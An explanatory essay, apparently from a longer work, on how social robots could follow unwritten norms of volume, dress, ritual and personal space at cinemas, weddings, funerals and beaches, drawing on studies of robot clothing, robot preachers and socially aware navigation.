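*Noise-Aware Lombard Speech Synthesis via Flow-GRPO for Intelligibility Optimization* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from October 2026 that gets larger gains in heavy noise. The system gives a speech generator a recording of the noise and the ratio of speech to noise. During training, each sentence the generator speaks is mixed with noise and passed to a speech recognizer. The generator earns a higher reward when the recognizer gets fewer words wrong, and a smaller reward for keeping the speaker's voice recognizable. It learned to raise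 its pitch and shift energy to higher frequencies as the noise grew, much as people do.

Twelve listeners then transcribed Mandarin sentences against a babble of voices. When the babble was 6 dB louder than the speech, they got 59.8% of the words right with the adapted voice and 36.7% with the unadapted one. The researchers fixed the ratio of speech to noise, so the gain came from the kind of voice and not from extra volume. That would help in a cinema, where a robot should get its message across at the lowest possible volume. But the voice would also be clearer to the stranger 1 m away, and the reward did not penalize that.

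Tuttösí, Ferrier-Barbut and colleagues (2026), in *Industry case studies of adapting TTS for smooth interactions*, know of no commercial speech system that reliably adapts to its listener or surroundings. Their robot, Mirokaï, greeted passengers at Lyon airport, where people standing 0.5 to 1.5 m away often couldn't hear it at full volume, and its loudspeaker distorted the sound. The team added a "noisy mode" that slows speech to 75% of normal speed and raises the pitch slightly as the volume goes up. People have complained less in demonstrations since then, but the team hasn't formally tested the mode. When they used it with care home residents, some found the voice too high.

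### What the noise level leaves open

Matching a voice to measured noise is thus nearly solved in research, though not yet in products. Judging how loudly to speak in a given situation is a separate problem that better microphones won't solve. A robot in a dark auditorium might measure 30 dB during a tense scene, when even a whisper is unwelcome, or just after the projector has broken down, when people will be chatting within a minute.

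It is also hard to program a robot to adjust its volume when strangers are nearby. Koike, Okafuji and Song (2026), in *Practical Insights into Designing Context-Aware Robot Voice Parameters in the Wild*, had six people try out a small guide robot in an Osaka shopping mall. The participants wanted the robot to speak more quietly when others were nearby, especially if they had asked for something like the way to an underwear store. But if it was too quiet, they lost track of what it was saying. A loudspeaker aimed only at the user might solve that, but they worried that they would seem to be talking to themselves.

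The researchers then ran the robot for eight days at three volumes, from about 70 to 85 dB, against background noise of 65 to 70 dB, and collected 725 usable questionnaires. Visitors rated the louder settings as louder, and older visitors were less likely to find the robot loud. The presence of bystanders made no significant difference to the volume ratings. Perhaps people care less about being overheard than they say in interviews, or perhaps few of these users had asked for anything private. Only users filled in the questionnaire, so the results leave out bystanders, who are the people who complain in a cinema.

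A designer could avoid much of the difficulty by having the robot copy the people around it, talking when they talk and keeping silent when they do. This would work in the foyer and after a projector breakdown. But a robot that waits for others to laugh would laugh late, and one that copies their silence wouldn't warn them of a fire they hadn't noticed. Copying also wouldn't help the robot decide whether to whisper a message or let it wait. Most people would whisper that a child at home has a fever and keep a missed delivery to themselves, but whether to mention a parking meter about to run out depends on the companion, the fine and how much of the film is left. A language model might supply such judgments, although models misjudge even whether it is acceptable to mumble during a film.

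In a fire, warning people matters more than keeping quiet, so the robot should be as loud as it can. Even then, a robot that airport passengers struggle to hear at arm's length may not be loud enough.

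## The wedding: what to wear

Wedding guests have to work out what to wear beforehand, often from two or three words on an invitation. A robot that speaks too loudly can lower its voice a second later, but a guest in the wrong clothes usually can't change until the evening. A household robot has to work out the same dress rules if it attends the wedding or if its owner asks it what to wear.

### A rule that depends on other people's clothes

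Few outfits are right or wrong by themselves. People compare a guest's clothes with the couple's, so a guest should look smart but not smarter than the bride. They also compare guests with each other, and a man in a dinner jacket looks foolish if everyone else came in linen. The hour matters, since British morning dress is for daytime weddings and black tie is for the evening. The place matters too, because thin heels sink into a lawn. Religious customs may also conflict, so a man covers his head in a synagogue but takes his hat off in most churches.

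The invitation settles some of this, but its terms are vague. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) gives the example of someone nervously wondering how "semi-formal" differs from "cocktail" attire. In practice, such words mean roughly what the guests think they mean. If most of the men take "semi-formal" to mean a suit without a tie, a man who wears one is slightly overdressed, even if he is correct according to an etiquette book. Guests often solve this by asking each other what they are wearing, and a robot could do that too.

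In Britain and the United States, the best-known rule is that guests don't wear white. As a line of code, "no guest wears white" would fail at once, because it forbids the white shirt under every uncle's suit. A better version needs conditions. A guest should avoid an outfit if all of these are true:

1. From across the room, its main color looks close to that of the bride's dress.
2. It is the kind of garment a bride might wear.
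3. The couple hasn't asked guests to wear that color.
4. The guest's religion or job doesn't require it.

The second condition lets the uncle keep his shirt. The third covers couples who want everyone in white for the photographs, and the fourth covers a priest's white robe or a naval officer's summer uniform. The first condition doesn't mention white because many Chinese and Indian brides wear red, and their guests may be expected to avoid it. Some Chinese brides change from a white gown into a red dress during the day, so a careful guest avoids both colors.

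Even this version misses objections that have nothing to do with what the bride is wearing. White is a traditional color of mourning in China and among Hindus in India, so an older relative there might object to a guest's white dress even though nobody could mistake the guest for a bride in red. The robot needs a separate rule for this.

The first condition is also hard to apply. Brides often keep the dress secret until the ceremony, so guests don't know which color to avoid. They go by local custom instead, which doesn't work when the couple come from countries with different customs. "Close to" has no agreed threshold either. Cream is too close and navy is fine, but people argue about a floral print on a white background. Guests react to whether a woman seems to be competing with the bride, and a programmer couldn't capture that by forbidding any dress that is more than half white. Many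 guests would forgive the bride's grandmother for a cream suit that they would hold against the groom's ex-girlfriend.

### Telling the waiter from the uncle

At a wedding, a robot has to use people's clothes to work out who they are, because it should treat the couple, the officiant, the relatives and the staff differently. It should offer champagne to guests but not to waiters, stay out of the aisle when the bride walks down it, and ask the venue manager, not the groom, about power sockets. A bride's white gown is easy to recognize, but a groom may wear the same suit as his groomsmen, with only a different flower in the buttonhole, and a sister's dress may not show that she is closer to the couple than a colleague is.

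Waiters are even harder to identify, since many dress like male guests. Suppose a wedding has 100 guests and 10 waiters, and all the waiters and 20 of the guests wear a black suit and a white shirt. Someone dressed this way has only a one in three chance of being a waiter. Suppose also that at any moment half the waiters and 1% of the guests are carrying a tray. Among the people in black suits, the robot can then expect 5 waiters and 0.2 guests with trays, so someone in a black suit who is carrying a tray has about a 96% chance of being a waiter. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a robot should consider what people are doing as well as what they are wearing.

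The robot should also consider which mistake is worse. Offering a waiter a drink is a little awkward. Handing a guest a dirty plate is an insult, and a worse one if he is among the few guests of his ethnic group and has been mistaken for staff before. The robot should therefore require much stronger evidence to treat someone as staff than to treat someone as a guest.

### A wreath for the officiant

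People will also interpret the robot's appearance. An early example is I-Fairy, a robot that led a wedding at a Tokyo restaurant in May 2010. Its manufacturer, Kokoro, described the wedding as the first led by a robot. I-Fairy was a seated machine about four feet tall, with flashing eyes and plastic pigtails. According to Reuters' *Robot takes on role of priest in high-tech wedding* (2010), it normally guided visitors around museums and science exhibits. For the wedding, it got a new program and a wreath of flowers.

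The wreath suited the occasion but didn't mark the robot as the officiant. On a human, it would suggest a bridesmaid or a flower girl. The guests could tell the robot's role from its place at the front and from lines such as "Please lift the bride's veil." *Eyes flashing, robot conducts wedding in Tokyo* (Alabaster, 2010) reported that when the bride came down the aisle in her white gown, almost everyone stood except the robot, which was bolted to its chair. The organizers in effect treated the robot as a participant while hiding its operator like equipment. He crouched behind a black curtain a few feet away and clicked commands into a computer.

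The guests had reason to be tolerant, because the bride worked for Kokoro and the groom was a robotics professor and one of its clients. So the event is weak evidence of how guests at an ordinary wedding would react to a robot officiant, let alone one without a wreath.

### Naked, staff, guest or equipment

In *What Robots Need From Clothing*, Friedman, Love and colleagues (2021) propose three uses for robot clothes: adapting a robot to its surroundings, protecting it, and signaling information such as its role. They count a covering as clothing only if it comes off, so a toy robot's built-in fur doesn't qualify. They illustrate their proposals with examples but ran no experiment.

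They point out that most robots work where nobody expects modesty of them. But they half-seriously suggest "wire modesty," because a covering protects cables from being pulled out and shows people which parts only a technician should touch. A robot in clothes can also trip over its trousers, catch its tie in a door or overheat.

Most robots still wear no clothes. Friedman, Weatherwax and Zhu (2026), in *Material Driven HRI Design*, found that only 14 of the 271 robots in an IEEE Spectrum guide did. They compare the usual glossy shell to a nude figure, but wedding guests would probably see a bare robot beside the loudspeakers as equipment, which nobody expects to wear clothes. Whether the robot has worn clothes before may matter more. If it wore a suit during the ceremony and later appeared without the trousers, it might well look undressed, even though it would not have looked undressed if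 it had arrived bare. *Nonverbal Cues in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that researchers have hardly studied partly dressed robots.

Many humanoids have white shells. Under the four conditions above, this doesn't break the rule against guests wearing white, because nobody would mistake a shell for a wedding dress. Relatives who associate white with mourning might still prefer the shell covered with a cloth.

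Dressing the robot creates the waiter problem again. In the 2021 paper, Friedman and colleagues say that a bow tie could mark a robot as either suited to a formal event or part of the service staff. If a robot came to help one guest eat, like the dining assistants described earlier, other guests might mistake it for a waiter and hand it their empty glasses. A good suit can also raise expectations too high. The researchers give the example of Sophia, an android that wears a professional-looking blazer in interviews but has a limited ability to hold a conversation.

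### What the experiments found

The clearest evidence that people infer what a robot does from its clothes comes from Dennler, Kian and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Robot Identity*. They showed 93 people in the United States pictures of a humanoid robot called Quori, without explaining what it was for, and asked which one or two tasks it could do. Some saw it bare, and others in a doctor's white coat or a hotel receptionist's vest.

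| Work that people mentioned | Bare robot | Robot in matching clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 1 of 29 answers | 12 of 64 answers (white coat) |
| Customer service | 8 of 39 answers | 29 of 54 answers (vest) |

The vest worked well, but about four in five answers about the robot in a white coat still didn't mention medicine.

A robot without clothes can still look gendered, which matters because wedding dress codes often differ for men and women. Quori's designers meant it to look gender-neutral. But when Dennler and colleagues asked 93 participants which version of the receptionist looked most feminine, 51 chose the bare robot, 40 chose the one in clothes cut for a woman, and 2 chose the one in clothes cut for a man.

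Clothes seem to have much less effect on whether people like a robot. In another of the team's studies, 273 people watched videos of Quori examining a patient and changing a hotel reservation. Neither its clothes nor its voice made a significant difference to how warm, competent or discomforting they found it. Hurtienne and Arnold's *The Naked Truth?* (2020) also found no effect when people rated a robot in formal dress, informal dress or no clothes. But Sugiyama and Kanoh (2023) cite a 2022 experiment by Hindriks and colleagues in which clothing changed first impressions of a robot's expertise and likability.

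A robot could also change clothes for each job, as a human helper might put on an apron. Yoshiwara and Kobayashi, in *Effect on User Impression of Robot's Task Dependent Uniform* (2021), tested this with 20 male students and a simulated household robot. For half of the students, the robot put on a new uniform before cleaning, collecting the laundry or cooking. The researchers made it do every job imperfectly, for instance by leaving pans in the sink. Students who saw the uniforms rated its actions as more appropriate, averaging 6.2 compared with 4.3, but they were not significantly more satisfied with the work. One of them found it odd that a robot without hair wore a hat to cook.

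The difference in appropriateness (p = .015) was the only significant result among 15 comparisons. If uniforms had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 20% chance of at least one result that strong. The same researchers' later work is another reason for caution. In *Does Robot Clothing Really Help?*, Yoshiwara and Kobayashi (2025) found that people preferred a clothed robot only for cooking, and that clothing was associated with worse impressions when the person and the robot did different tasks in a shared space.

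This research suggests that a uniform will help guests guess what a robot is for, but it gives little reason to expect that a suit will make them like the robot more. None of the research tested whether a robot was dressed properly for an occasion.

### Robots for hire

Companies have started dressing robots anyway. The home cleaners that Tau Robotics hires out in San Francisco wear company uniforms and have names such as Chelsea and Elon, according to Maule. The uniform shows that the robot is there to work and identifies who sent it, while the name makes it sound more like a person. 1X covers its home robot Neo in soft knitted fabric. If the owner can take the fabric off, it counts as clothing under the 2021 definition, but most people would probably see it as the robot's skin. The fabric makes the robot look safe to touch and suited to a living room, but it wouldn't show guests at a wedding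 what the robot was there to do.

GDN Online reports that AgiBot, a Shanghai company, rents out a robot ring bearer for $1,380 a day, including delivery and technical support. Xinhua's *Rise of China's robot rental boom* describes a Shanghai wedding where an AgiBot X2 carried the rings down the aisle in a miniature suit and a red bow tie. The bow tie was unlikely to confuse anyone about what the robot was there to do, because the robot was holding the rings. If a technician comes too, someone also has to decide whether that person should dress as a guest or stay out of sight.

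### Asking the hosts

A robot could avoid a lot of this guesswork by asking the hosts. This is the best approach for its own appearance, since only they can say whether they want a robot in the photographs and what it should wear. The robot can also ask whether guests may wear white and what "semi-formal" means. Sending a photograph of the outfit and asking "Is this all right?" works better than describing it, because the hosts and the robot don't need to agree on what the words mean.

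But the robot first has to decide whom to ask, because the couple, the parents who are paying and the two families may want different things. In Tokyo the couple said that their families supported the robot officiant, which made that decision easy. The robot also has to avoid asking too many questions or asking them too late. If each of 100 guests sends five questions, the couple has 500 to answer, and the bride can't answer any while she is walking down the aisle.

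Hosts also leave out whatever seems obvious to them. A family that associates white with mourning may never mention it, and a robot that doesn't know about the custom won't know to ask. The robot also can't take every answer literally. If the hosts say "Wear whatever you like", swimming trunks are still a bad choice, because the phrase is often a polite way of saying that they trust a guest to know what is suitable.

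Some questions can cause offense. Asking a guest in a black suit whether he is a waiter is only slightly less rude than handing him a plate. Asking a woman whether she is the groom's mother could offend her if she is his sister.

Even a clear answer from the right person reaches only whoever asked. If the bride gives a friend permission to wear white, the other guests won't know and may disapprove of the friend all afternoon.

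## The funeral: ritual

A wedding guest who is unsure of the rules can ask the couple, but few people would ask a widow about them on the morning of her husband's funeral. She may not know the answers anyway, because many families leave the details to a priest and an undertaker. Guests mostly rely on remembering earlier funerals and watching the person in front of them.

They have to watch closely because much of a funeral is ritual, a conventional sequence of actions whose exact form matters even though it has no evident physical purpose. A robot could work out that it should whisper in a cinema because people came to hear the film, but no similar fact explains why a mourner takes three pinches of incense and not two.

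### Why the form can't come from a goal

*Religion and Morality*, a review of psychological research, calls such behavior causally opaque. Nobody can explain in physical terms, even in principle, how a ritual's actions bring about its goal, if it has a stated one. When anthropologists ask people why they perform a ceremony in a certain way, the answer is often that the ancestors did it like that, or that someone older would know. The people asked still find the question sensible because they assume the actions mean something.

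Researchers including Cristine Legare, Patricia Herrmann and Harvey Whitehouse use the term "ritual stance" for the attitude of someone who treats an action as a convention and copies it as it stands. Someone learning to use a tool can be more selective. If a cook taps a tin twice before opening it, a learner who understands the tin opener can skip the tapping, and if that was a mistake, the tin will stay shut. *The direct perception hypothesis* argues that people copy an action less exactly when they can see its purpose. Even preschoolers copy more faithfully when an action has no apparent practical use, according to *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*.

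A robot's planner, the software that chooses its actions toward a goal, is much better suited to the tin than to this ritual. If its goal were to burn incense for the dead man, it might tip the whole box onto the charcoal, which would meet the goal without the 80 guests walking to the altar, so someone has to give it the sequence of steps. It would also get little feedback, since the only sign of a mistake is how the mourners react, and grieving people often don't object.

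They may still mind. *When alterations are violations* (Stein, Schroeder and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 4,213 people, which found that even minor changes to group rituals provoke moral outrage. In pilot studies, failing to complete a fraternity initiation activity caused more outrage when the activity was more ritualistic. The findings need some caution because Francesca Gino co-authored the paper. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025 after concluding that she had committed misconduct in other research, which she denies. Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report the source of their data, has an entry for this paper.

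### A Japanese Buddhist funeral

Much of a typical Buddhist funeral in Japan could be in a robot's memory before it arrives. The details vary by region and by school of Buddhism, but for a guest it goes roughly like this:

| Step | What a robot could know beforehand | What depends on the people there |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving | Wear black. Hand over condolence money in a special envelope, sign the book, and say quietly "Goshūshō-sama desu", a set phrase of condolence | How much to give, which depends on how close the guest was, and whether the family is accepting money |
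| Sitting | The family sits nearest the altar. Everyone is silent while the priest chants | Whether an old friend sits with the relatives |
| Going up to the altar | The chief mourner goes first, then close family, other relatives and the remaining guests | How long to wait if someone breaks down at the altar |
| Offering incense | Bow to the family and then to the portrait. Take a pinch of powdered incense, raise it to the forehead, drop it on the charcoal, put the hands together, bow and step back | How many pinches to take, since staff may ask for just one if the line is long |
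| Leaving | Guests may lay flowers in the coffin before it closes, and they bow as the hearse drives away | Whether the family wants to be alone at the coffin |

The incense step varies by school of Buddhism. Followers of Jōdo Shinshū, one of the largest schools, don't raise the incense to the forehead. Guests also avoid expressions such as "again and again", which might suggest that another death will follow. A programmer could store all of these rules, and most of them are probably in a language model's training data.

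The right-hand column is harder. If the widow is sobbing at the altar, the next guest has to judge whether she wants another moment or an arm to lean on, and whether a daughter is already getting up to help. A guest can usually leave comforting her to the family, whereas a waiter who sees a diner crying may need to do something.

An action that is proper in one setting can be offensive in another. After a Japanese cremation, relatives pick the bones out of the ashes with chopsticks, and two people may hold the same bone or pass it between them. For this reason, Japanese diners don't pass food from one pair of chopsticks to another. A robot helping someone eat could easily break this rule, because passing food this way is efficient.

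### The same acts at a Jewish funeral

An Orthodox Jewish funeral takes place as soon as possible, often within a day of the death, which leaves little time to look up the customs. The coffin is plain and closed, and men cover their heads. The closest relatives each tear a piece of clothing. Guests usually bring no flowers, and by tradition they don't try to comfort the mourners until after the burial.

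At a Jewish burial, people take turns shoveling earth onto the coffin. In many communities each person sticks the shovel back into the earth for the next one to pick up, so as not to pass grief from hand to hand. Afterwards the guests form two lines. As the mourners walk between them, the guests say a set sentence asking God to comfort them among the mourners of Zion and Jerusalem. Visitors to the family's home in the following days wait for a mourner to speak first.

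Several things that were correct in Japan would be wrong here. The phrase of condolence at the door comes too early. Burning incense and bowing to a portrait of the dead would look like worshiping an image, which Judaism forbids. Ordinary good manners can also fail. Engineers teach robots to hand over tools politely, with the handle toward the other person, but a robot that did this with the shovel would break the custom.

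A robot could get through most of the incense line by copying the person in front of it. At the Jewish funeral, if that person were the dead man's brother, the robot might tear its jacket as he does, although this ritual is for close relatives. To copy correctly, the robot has to know which mourners have the same role as it does.

A robot that knows the tradition also needs to know how the family has changed it. The dead woman may have asked everyone to wear yellow, or her sons may have left her religion. The family and the clergy can usually make such changes, but a guest can't. A robot that saw yellow dresses at one funeral shouldn't conclude that black is optional at the next.

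### Whose respect a bow expresses

People also expect the ritual to express grief or respect. A guest who offers incense perfectly but looks bored might offend the mourners, even though nobody minds if a guest in tears fumbles it. People could even object to a robot's precision if it held every bow at exactly the same angle for the same length of time.

Whether a robot's bow is sincere depends partly on why it bows. If it copies the person ahead of it without information about what bowing is for, it is imitating. If it bows because guests do and the family expects it to, it is complying in Malle, Bello and Scheutz's sense, which doesn't require grief. But if its makers add a trembling voice to make the family think it is grieving, the bow becomes pretense.

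Human guests often bow without grief too. A sales manager may bow at the funeral of a client they barely knew, and nobody calls the bow fake, because the manager means to show respect to the family. It is much less clear that a robot can mean anything by a bow, but it can deliver a person's respects, as a wreath does. If its owner is ill, the robot can truthfully say, "Mrs. Sato asked me to tell you how sorry she is," whereas "I'm so sorry for your loss" would claim a feeling that nobody has shown the robot to have.

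### Robots in robes

Companies and temples have mostly given robots the role of priest. In August 2017 Nissei Eco, a Japanese plastics manufacturer that also offers funeral services, presented the humanoid robot Pepper as a Buddhist priest at a trade fair in Tokyo. *Cybernetic Funeral Systems* (Arnold, Gould and colleagues, 2021) describes how Pepper wore robes, chanted sutras (Buddhist scriptures) and struck a wooden instrument and a bell with mallets strapped to its arms. Hiring Pepper would have cost 50,000 yen ($457) per funeral, compared with more than 240,000 yen for a human priest, according to *Japanese company unveils robot priest that can read scriptures at funerals* (Reuters, 2017).

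The company had programmed Pepper with sutras for different Buddhist sects, which a robot can store beforehand. Arnold and colleagues note that Pepper and the mourners would not have interacted during the ritual, so the robot would have avoided most of the judgments in the right-hand column. But the Wall Street Journal's *Humanoid Robot Keeps Getting Fired From His Jobs* (2021) reported that Pepper kept breaking down in practice runs, and the company sent it back. The manager of the funeral business feared that it would stop in the middle of a ceremony, which the family could not repeat.

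Two new robot monks appeared in 2026. In February, Kyoto University presented Buddharoid, which wears a plain gray robe and draws on Buddhist scriptures to answer personal questions. Its developers think such machines could help with Japan's shortage of monks, according to Africanews' *Japon : le moine robot « Buddharoid » fait ses débuts à Kyoto* (2026). In May, the Jogye Order, South Korea's largest Buddhist sect, ordained a robot called Gabi at a temple in Seoul. Unitree confirmed that Gabi is one of its G1 robots, according to Global Times' *Unitree confirms with GT after its G1 humanoid robot reportedly ordained* (2026).

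The monks changed the ritual for Gabi. Instead of burning its arm with incense, they put a festival sticker on it, and they adapted the five precepts so that it promised, among other things, to obey humans, not to deceive and not to overcharge. IBTimes UK's *Humanoid Robot Gabi Becomes South Korea's First 'Honourary Monk'* reported that someone was controlling Gabi's movements remotely and that the voice was a recording of Hong Min-suk, a manager at the order. Hong wasn't taking the vows himself, so it is hard to say who, if anyone, was promising anything. Temple officials say the ritual's purpose is symbolic.

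### What robot preachers do to commitment

The best evidence on how worshipers respond to robot clergy comes from Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*. The researchers first surveyed 398 visitors to the Kodaiji temple in Kyoto, where Mindar, a robot in the form of the Buddhist deity of mercy, has preached since 2019. The visitors had just heard either Mindar or a human preacher in the building next door. Each received 1,000 yen (about $8) and could donate some or all of it to the temple. Sixty-eight percent of those who had heard Mindar gave something, compared with 80% of those who had heard the human. On a credibility scale from 1 to 5, visitors rated human preachers 3.51 and Mindar 3.12, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations.

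The researchers hadn't assigned visitors to a preacher, and the two groups heard different sermons. Only 39% of Mindar's listeners believed in God, compared with 62% of the other group. The gap in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for religious belief and earlier donations, but other differences could still explain some of it.

Their second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, fixed both problems. A robot and a human preached the same sermon on different, randomly assigned days. Among 239 visitors, those who heard the robot gave about 27% less, according to the researchers' statistical model. They rated the preacher 1.15 points lower for credibility on the five-point scale, and the temple 0.80 points lower. However, the study lasted only two weeks and the researchers randomized days, not people, so one or two unusual days could have affected the result more than the analysis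 allows for.

In the third study, 274 Christians read the same sermon online. Some were told that a preacher had written it, and others that an AI program had. Those who thought it was by an AI expected to feel less committed to their religion if they heard it at their place of worship (5.41 out of 10, compared with 6.41 for the preacher, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations). The gap in credibility was much larger (4.40 compared with 7.55), but one of the three questions behind that score asked whether the author believed the sermon, and an AI was always likely to score low on that question.

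Jackson and colleagues suggest that people trust preachers who make sacrifices that would be too great for someone who didn't believe, such as staying celibate. The same could apply to funeral guests, although none of the studies tested it. A colleague who takes a day off and stands in the rain shows the family that the dead man mattered, but a robot may not, because it gives up nothing by being there.

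### Whether it should come at all

One argument for robot clergy is that some families have no priest or can't afford one. Religions have also long used devices, such as Tibetan Buddhist prayer wheels that wind or water can turn. Noah Namgoong, a Zen teacher, found Gabi's ordination strange and doubts that a robot has a mind. But he said that a monk's job is to help others free themselves, so a robot that helps with this could be useful, according to Infobae's *Este es Gabi, el primer robot humanoide que se convierte en monje* (2026). A monk watching Pepper in 2017 told Reuters that spirit is the foundation of religion, and that the test was whether people could impart it to a machine.

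The case for a robot is stronger when it stands in for a particular mourner, because others can see whose grief it conveys and don't have to wonder whether the grief is real. CARL, a screen on a wheeled base that American funeral homes could lease from 2015, let people attend from far away. Arnold and colleagues quote a funeral director about a woman who was considering a 1,500-mile flight to spend a few minutes with her dead brother. She said goodbye through CARL instead, in tears. That director offered the service, however, and others worried that the machine would distract people from the dead.

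A robot that helps a frail man walk to the altar also has a good reason to be there, and it doesn't need to act as a mourner. It should steady him while he bows, and it probably shouldn't bow itself unless the family has asked it to.

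## The beach: distance, looking and play

A robot has to stand close to a frail mourner to steady him by the arm, but on a beach it mostly has to keep away from people. Engineers know a lot about how to make it do that. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (2023) reports that nearly all methods for moving politely among people account for personal space, while only some include any other norm.

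The anthropologist Edward T. Hall coined the term *proxemics* for the study of the distances people keep from one another. He divided the space around a person into four rings, which *Socially reactive navigation models for mobile robots in dynamic environments* (2023) lists as intimate (up to 0.45 m), personal (0.45 to 1.2 m), social (1.2 to 3.6 m) and public (beyond 3.6 m). Generally, partners and small children may enter the first ring, friends the second, and strangers who have business with the person the third.

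Later researchers adjusted the rings. People care more about the space in front of them, so some models use an egg shape, and others stretch the space in the direction a person is walking. *Social Robot Navigation with Adaptive Proxemics Based on Emotions* (2024) adds that this space can grow or shrink with a person's mood. These models suit upright people, but a sunbather lying on her back faces the sky, so it isn't obvious which way the egg should point.

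### Putting a price on disturbing people

Navigation software usually works with a map on which every spot has a cost. *Defining Adaptive Proxemic Zones for Activity-aware Navigation* (2020) describes how a robot builds such a map in layers. One layer marks the obstacles that its lasers and cameras detect. Another enlarges each obstacle by the robot's own radius, so that the robot doesn't clip it. A social layer then adds a cost around each person, often in the shape of a bell curve that is highest at the person and falls off with distance. The planner looks for the route with the lowest total:

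total cost = length of the route + penalties for disturbing people

Suppose a robot is bringing drinks to its owner, and a family has spread its towels across the direct route. That route is 20 m long, and the programmer has set the penalty for walking through a family at 10, so its total is 30. The way around is 28 m and disturbs nobody, so the robot goes around. If the penalty were 5, the direct route's total would be 25, and the robot would walk between the towels. The choice changes at a penalty of 8, because the detour is 8 m longer.

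The penalty serves much the same purpose as normative demand, except that the programmer has to express it in meters. The right number depends on the errand. At 1 m per second, the detour adds 8 seconds, which doesn't matter for drinks but could matter if someone on the beach needs a defibrillator. The number also depends on the family, who would mind the robot more while changing a baby than after waving it through.

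If the penalty for walking through the family is fixed, the robot will do it whenever the detour is long enough. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021) describes planners that rule out the space around people altogether, but on a packed beach that could leave the robot with no route.

When two people are close together, their bell curves add up, so a robot is penalized more for passing between them than for passing beside them, even if the software has no information that they are together. Suppose they lie 2 m apart, and each adds a penalty of 1 at the center that falls to 0.61 at 1 m and 0.01 at 3 m. A robot passing midway between them is 1 m from both, so the penalty there is 1.22. If it passes 1 m to the outside of one of them, it is 3 m from the other and the penalty is 0.62, about half as much. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based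 Reward Modeling* (2026) uses this effect to discourage a robot from cutting through groups. It works for a couple lying side by side, but it would also keep the robot from passing between two strangers who would hardly notice.

### Manners with a dial

Choosing penalties by hand is tedious, and a robot that learns them in training usually needs more training to change them. *SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner with four settings that the user can change while the robot is moving. They control how much distance the robot keeps, which side it passes on, how readily it gives way, and how strongly it avoids splitting up groups. Each setting ranges from -1 to +1.

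The researchers wrote a cost function much like the one above, with separate terms for entering personal space, approaching from behind, cutting in front of someone, splitting a group and so on. They used it to generate example routes, each with only one of the four settings changed. Then they trained a diffusion model to imitate the examples. The model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a route is left. To combine settings, it calculates how each one would alter the route and adds the changes together. A separate program then adjusts the route to fit the robot's physical limits, and stops the robot if it can't find a safe version.

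In 500 simulated crowds the planner reached its goal 99% of the time. For each of ten earlier planners, there was some value of the distance setting at which SoGuDiff was both faster and less intrusive. Turning that setting from -1 to +1 in a second set of scenes raised the average distance to the nearest person from 2.27 m to 3.28 m. These are good results for a hallway or a shopping street. A crowded beach needs something more awkward, since the robot has to pass close to people but still go around each family. Schaible and colleagues tested almost exactly this combination:

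| Setting | Average distance to nearest person | Share of time spent between two people walking together |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.38 m | 18.0% |
| Respect groups | 2.42 m | 7.5% |
| Pass close | 2.27 m | 20.3% |
| Pass close and respect groups | 2.29 m | 17.2% |
| Keep far away | 3.28 m | 0.0% |

The instruction to respect groups hardly worked when the robot was allowed to pass close to people. Schaible and colleagues note that one setting can dominate when two conflict, and that their planner has no explicit representation of a group. The robot protected groups best by keeping far away, but the researchers warn that this can make a robot freeze in a dense crowd. Someone also has to choose the settings, and they leave for future work a robot that chooses them based on its surroundings.

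### Towels nobody is lying on

If the family with the towels goes for a swim, a planner that penalizes only routes through people's personal space will treat 20 m of sand as open and take the direct route. The towels may not count as obstacles, since they are so thin that a laser scanning at knee height passes over them. People would still walk around the spot, because they know that towels, bags and umbrellas mark a territory and that the owners are coming back.

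A programmer can make a robot avoid towels, but it is harder to specify how long a towel should reserve a place. Most people would respect a towel left for the length of a swim, but many get annoyed when other hotel guests leave towels on sunbeds at six in the morning.

People also find it hard to say how much space they claim. Smithsonian Magazine's *How Big of a Spot Can You Claim on the Beach?* recounts a 1981 study in which a researcher handed out questionnaires on German and French beaches while a helper noted the width and depth of each group's territory. Men took up more space than women, and larger groups took up less space per person. Both nationalities claimed less space than Americans had in earlier data. The French found the idea of beach territory confusing because they thought the beach belonged to everyone, but the helper could still measure the space where they had put their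 things. A robot that relied on their answers might wrongly conclude that it could settle anywhere.

The acceptable distance also depends on how full the beach is. On a beach 100 m long and 30 m deep, 30 evenly spread groups would each have 100 m² and be about 10 m from the next, measured from center to center. With 300 groups, each would have 10 m² and be about 3.2 m from the next, which leaves little more than a meter between their towels. People accept this gap on a crowded beach at noon, but a stranger who lay down a meter away on a nearly empty beach at eight in the morning would alarm them. Hall's rings don't capture this difference, because the distance is the same in both cases.

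In a 2012 TripAdvisor survey of 1,400 Americans, also reported by Smithsonian Magazine, 27% put the closest acceptable distance from a stranger on a crowded beach at three feet (0.9 m), 15% at four feet and 26% at six feet. Three feet is well inside what Hall called personal space, so a robot that followed his figures would refuse a spot that many people consider fine. A robot that always kept three feet away would be too close for at least 41% of respondents. A better rule would be to take the middle of the largest gap between people. The distance would then shrink as the beach filled between morning and noon, and a robot could calculate it from a single picture of the beach.

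A robot that keeps the correct distance could still annoy its neighbors. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a 1.7 m robot casts a shadow almost 3 m long, so it can stand well outside a sunbather's personal space and still block the sun. Shaking out a towel bothers only people downwind, even several meters away. A programmer who thinks of sun and wind can add both to the cost map, since neither is hard to measure.

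### Seeing without staring

Beaches also have their own rules about dress. In the 1910s, bathers in Los Angeles caused outrage by wearing their bathing costumes in the streets next to the beach, according to the urban studies journal Métropolitiques. Churchmen and upper-class ladies' clubs protested, and police began making arrests. Few people there would object today, but some Mediterranean resorts still fine people who wear swimwear in the shopping streets. In these resorts, a bikini that is normal on the sand is an offense a hundred meters inland, and a beach bar halfway between might accept it until dinner.

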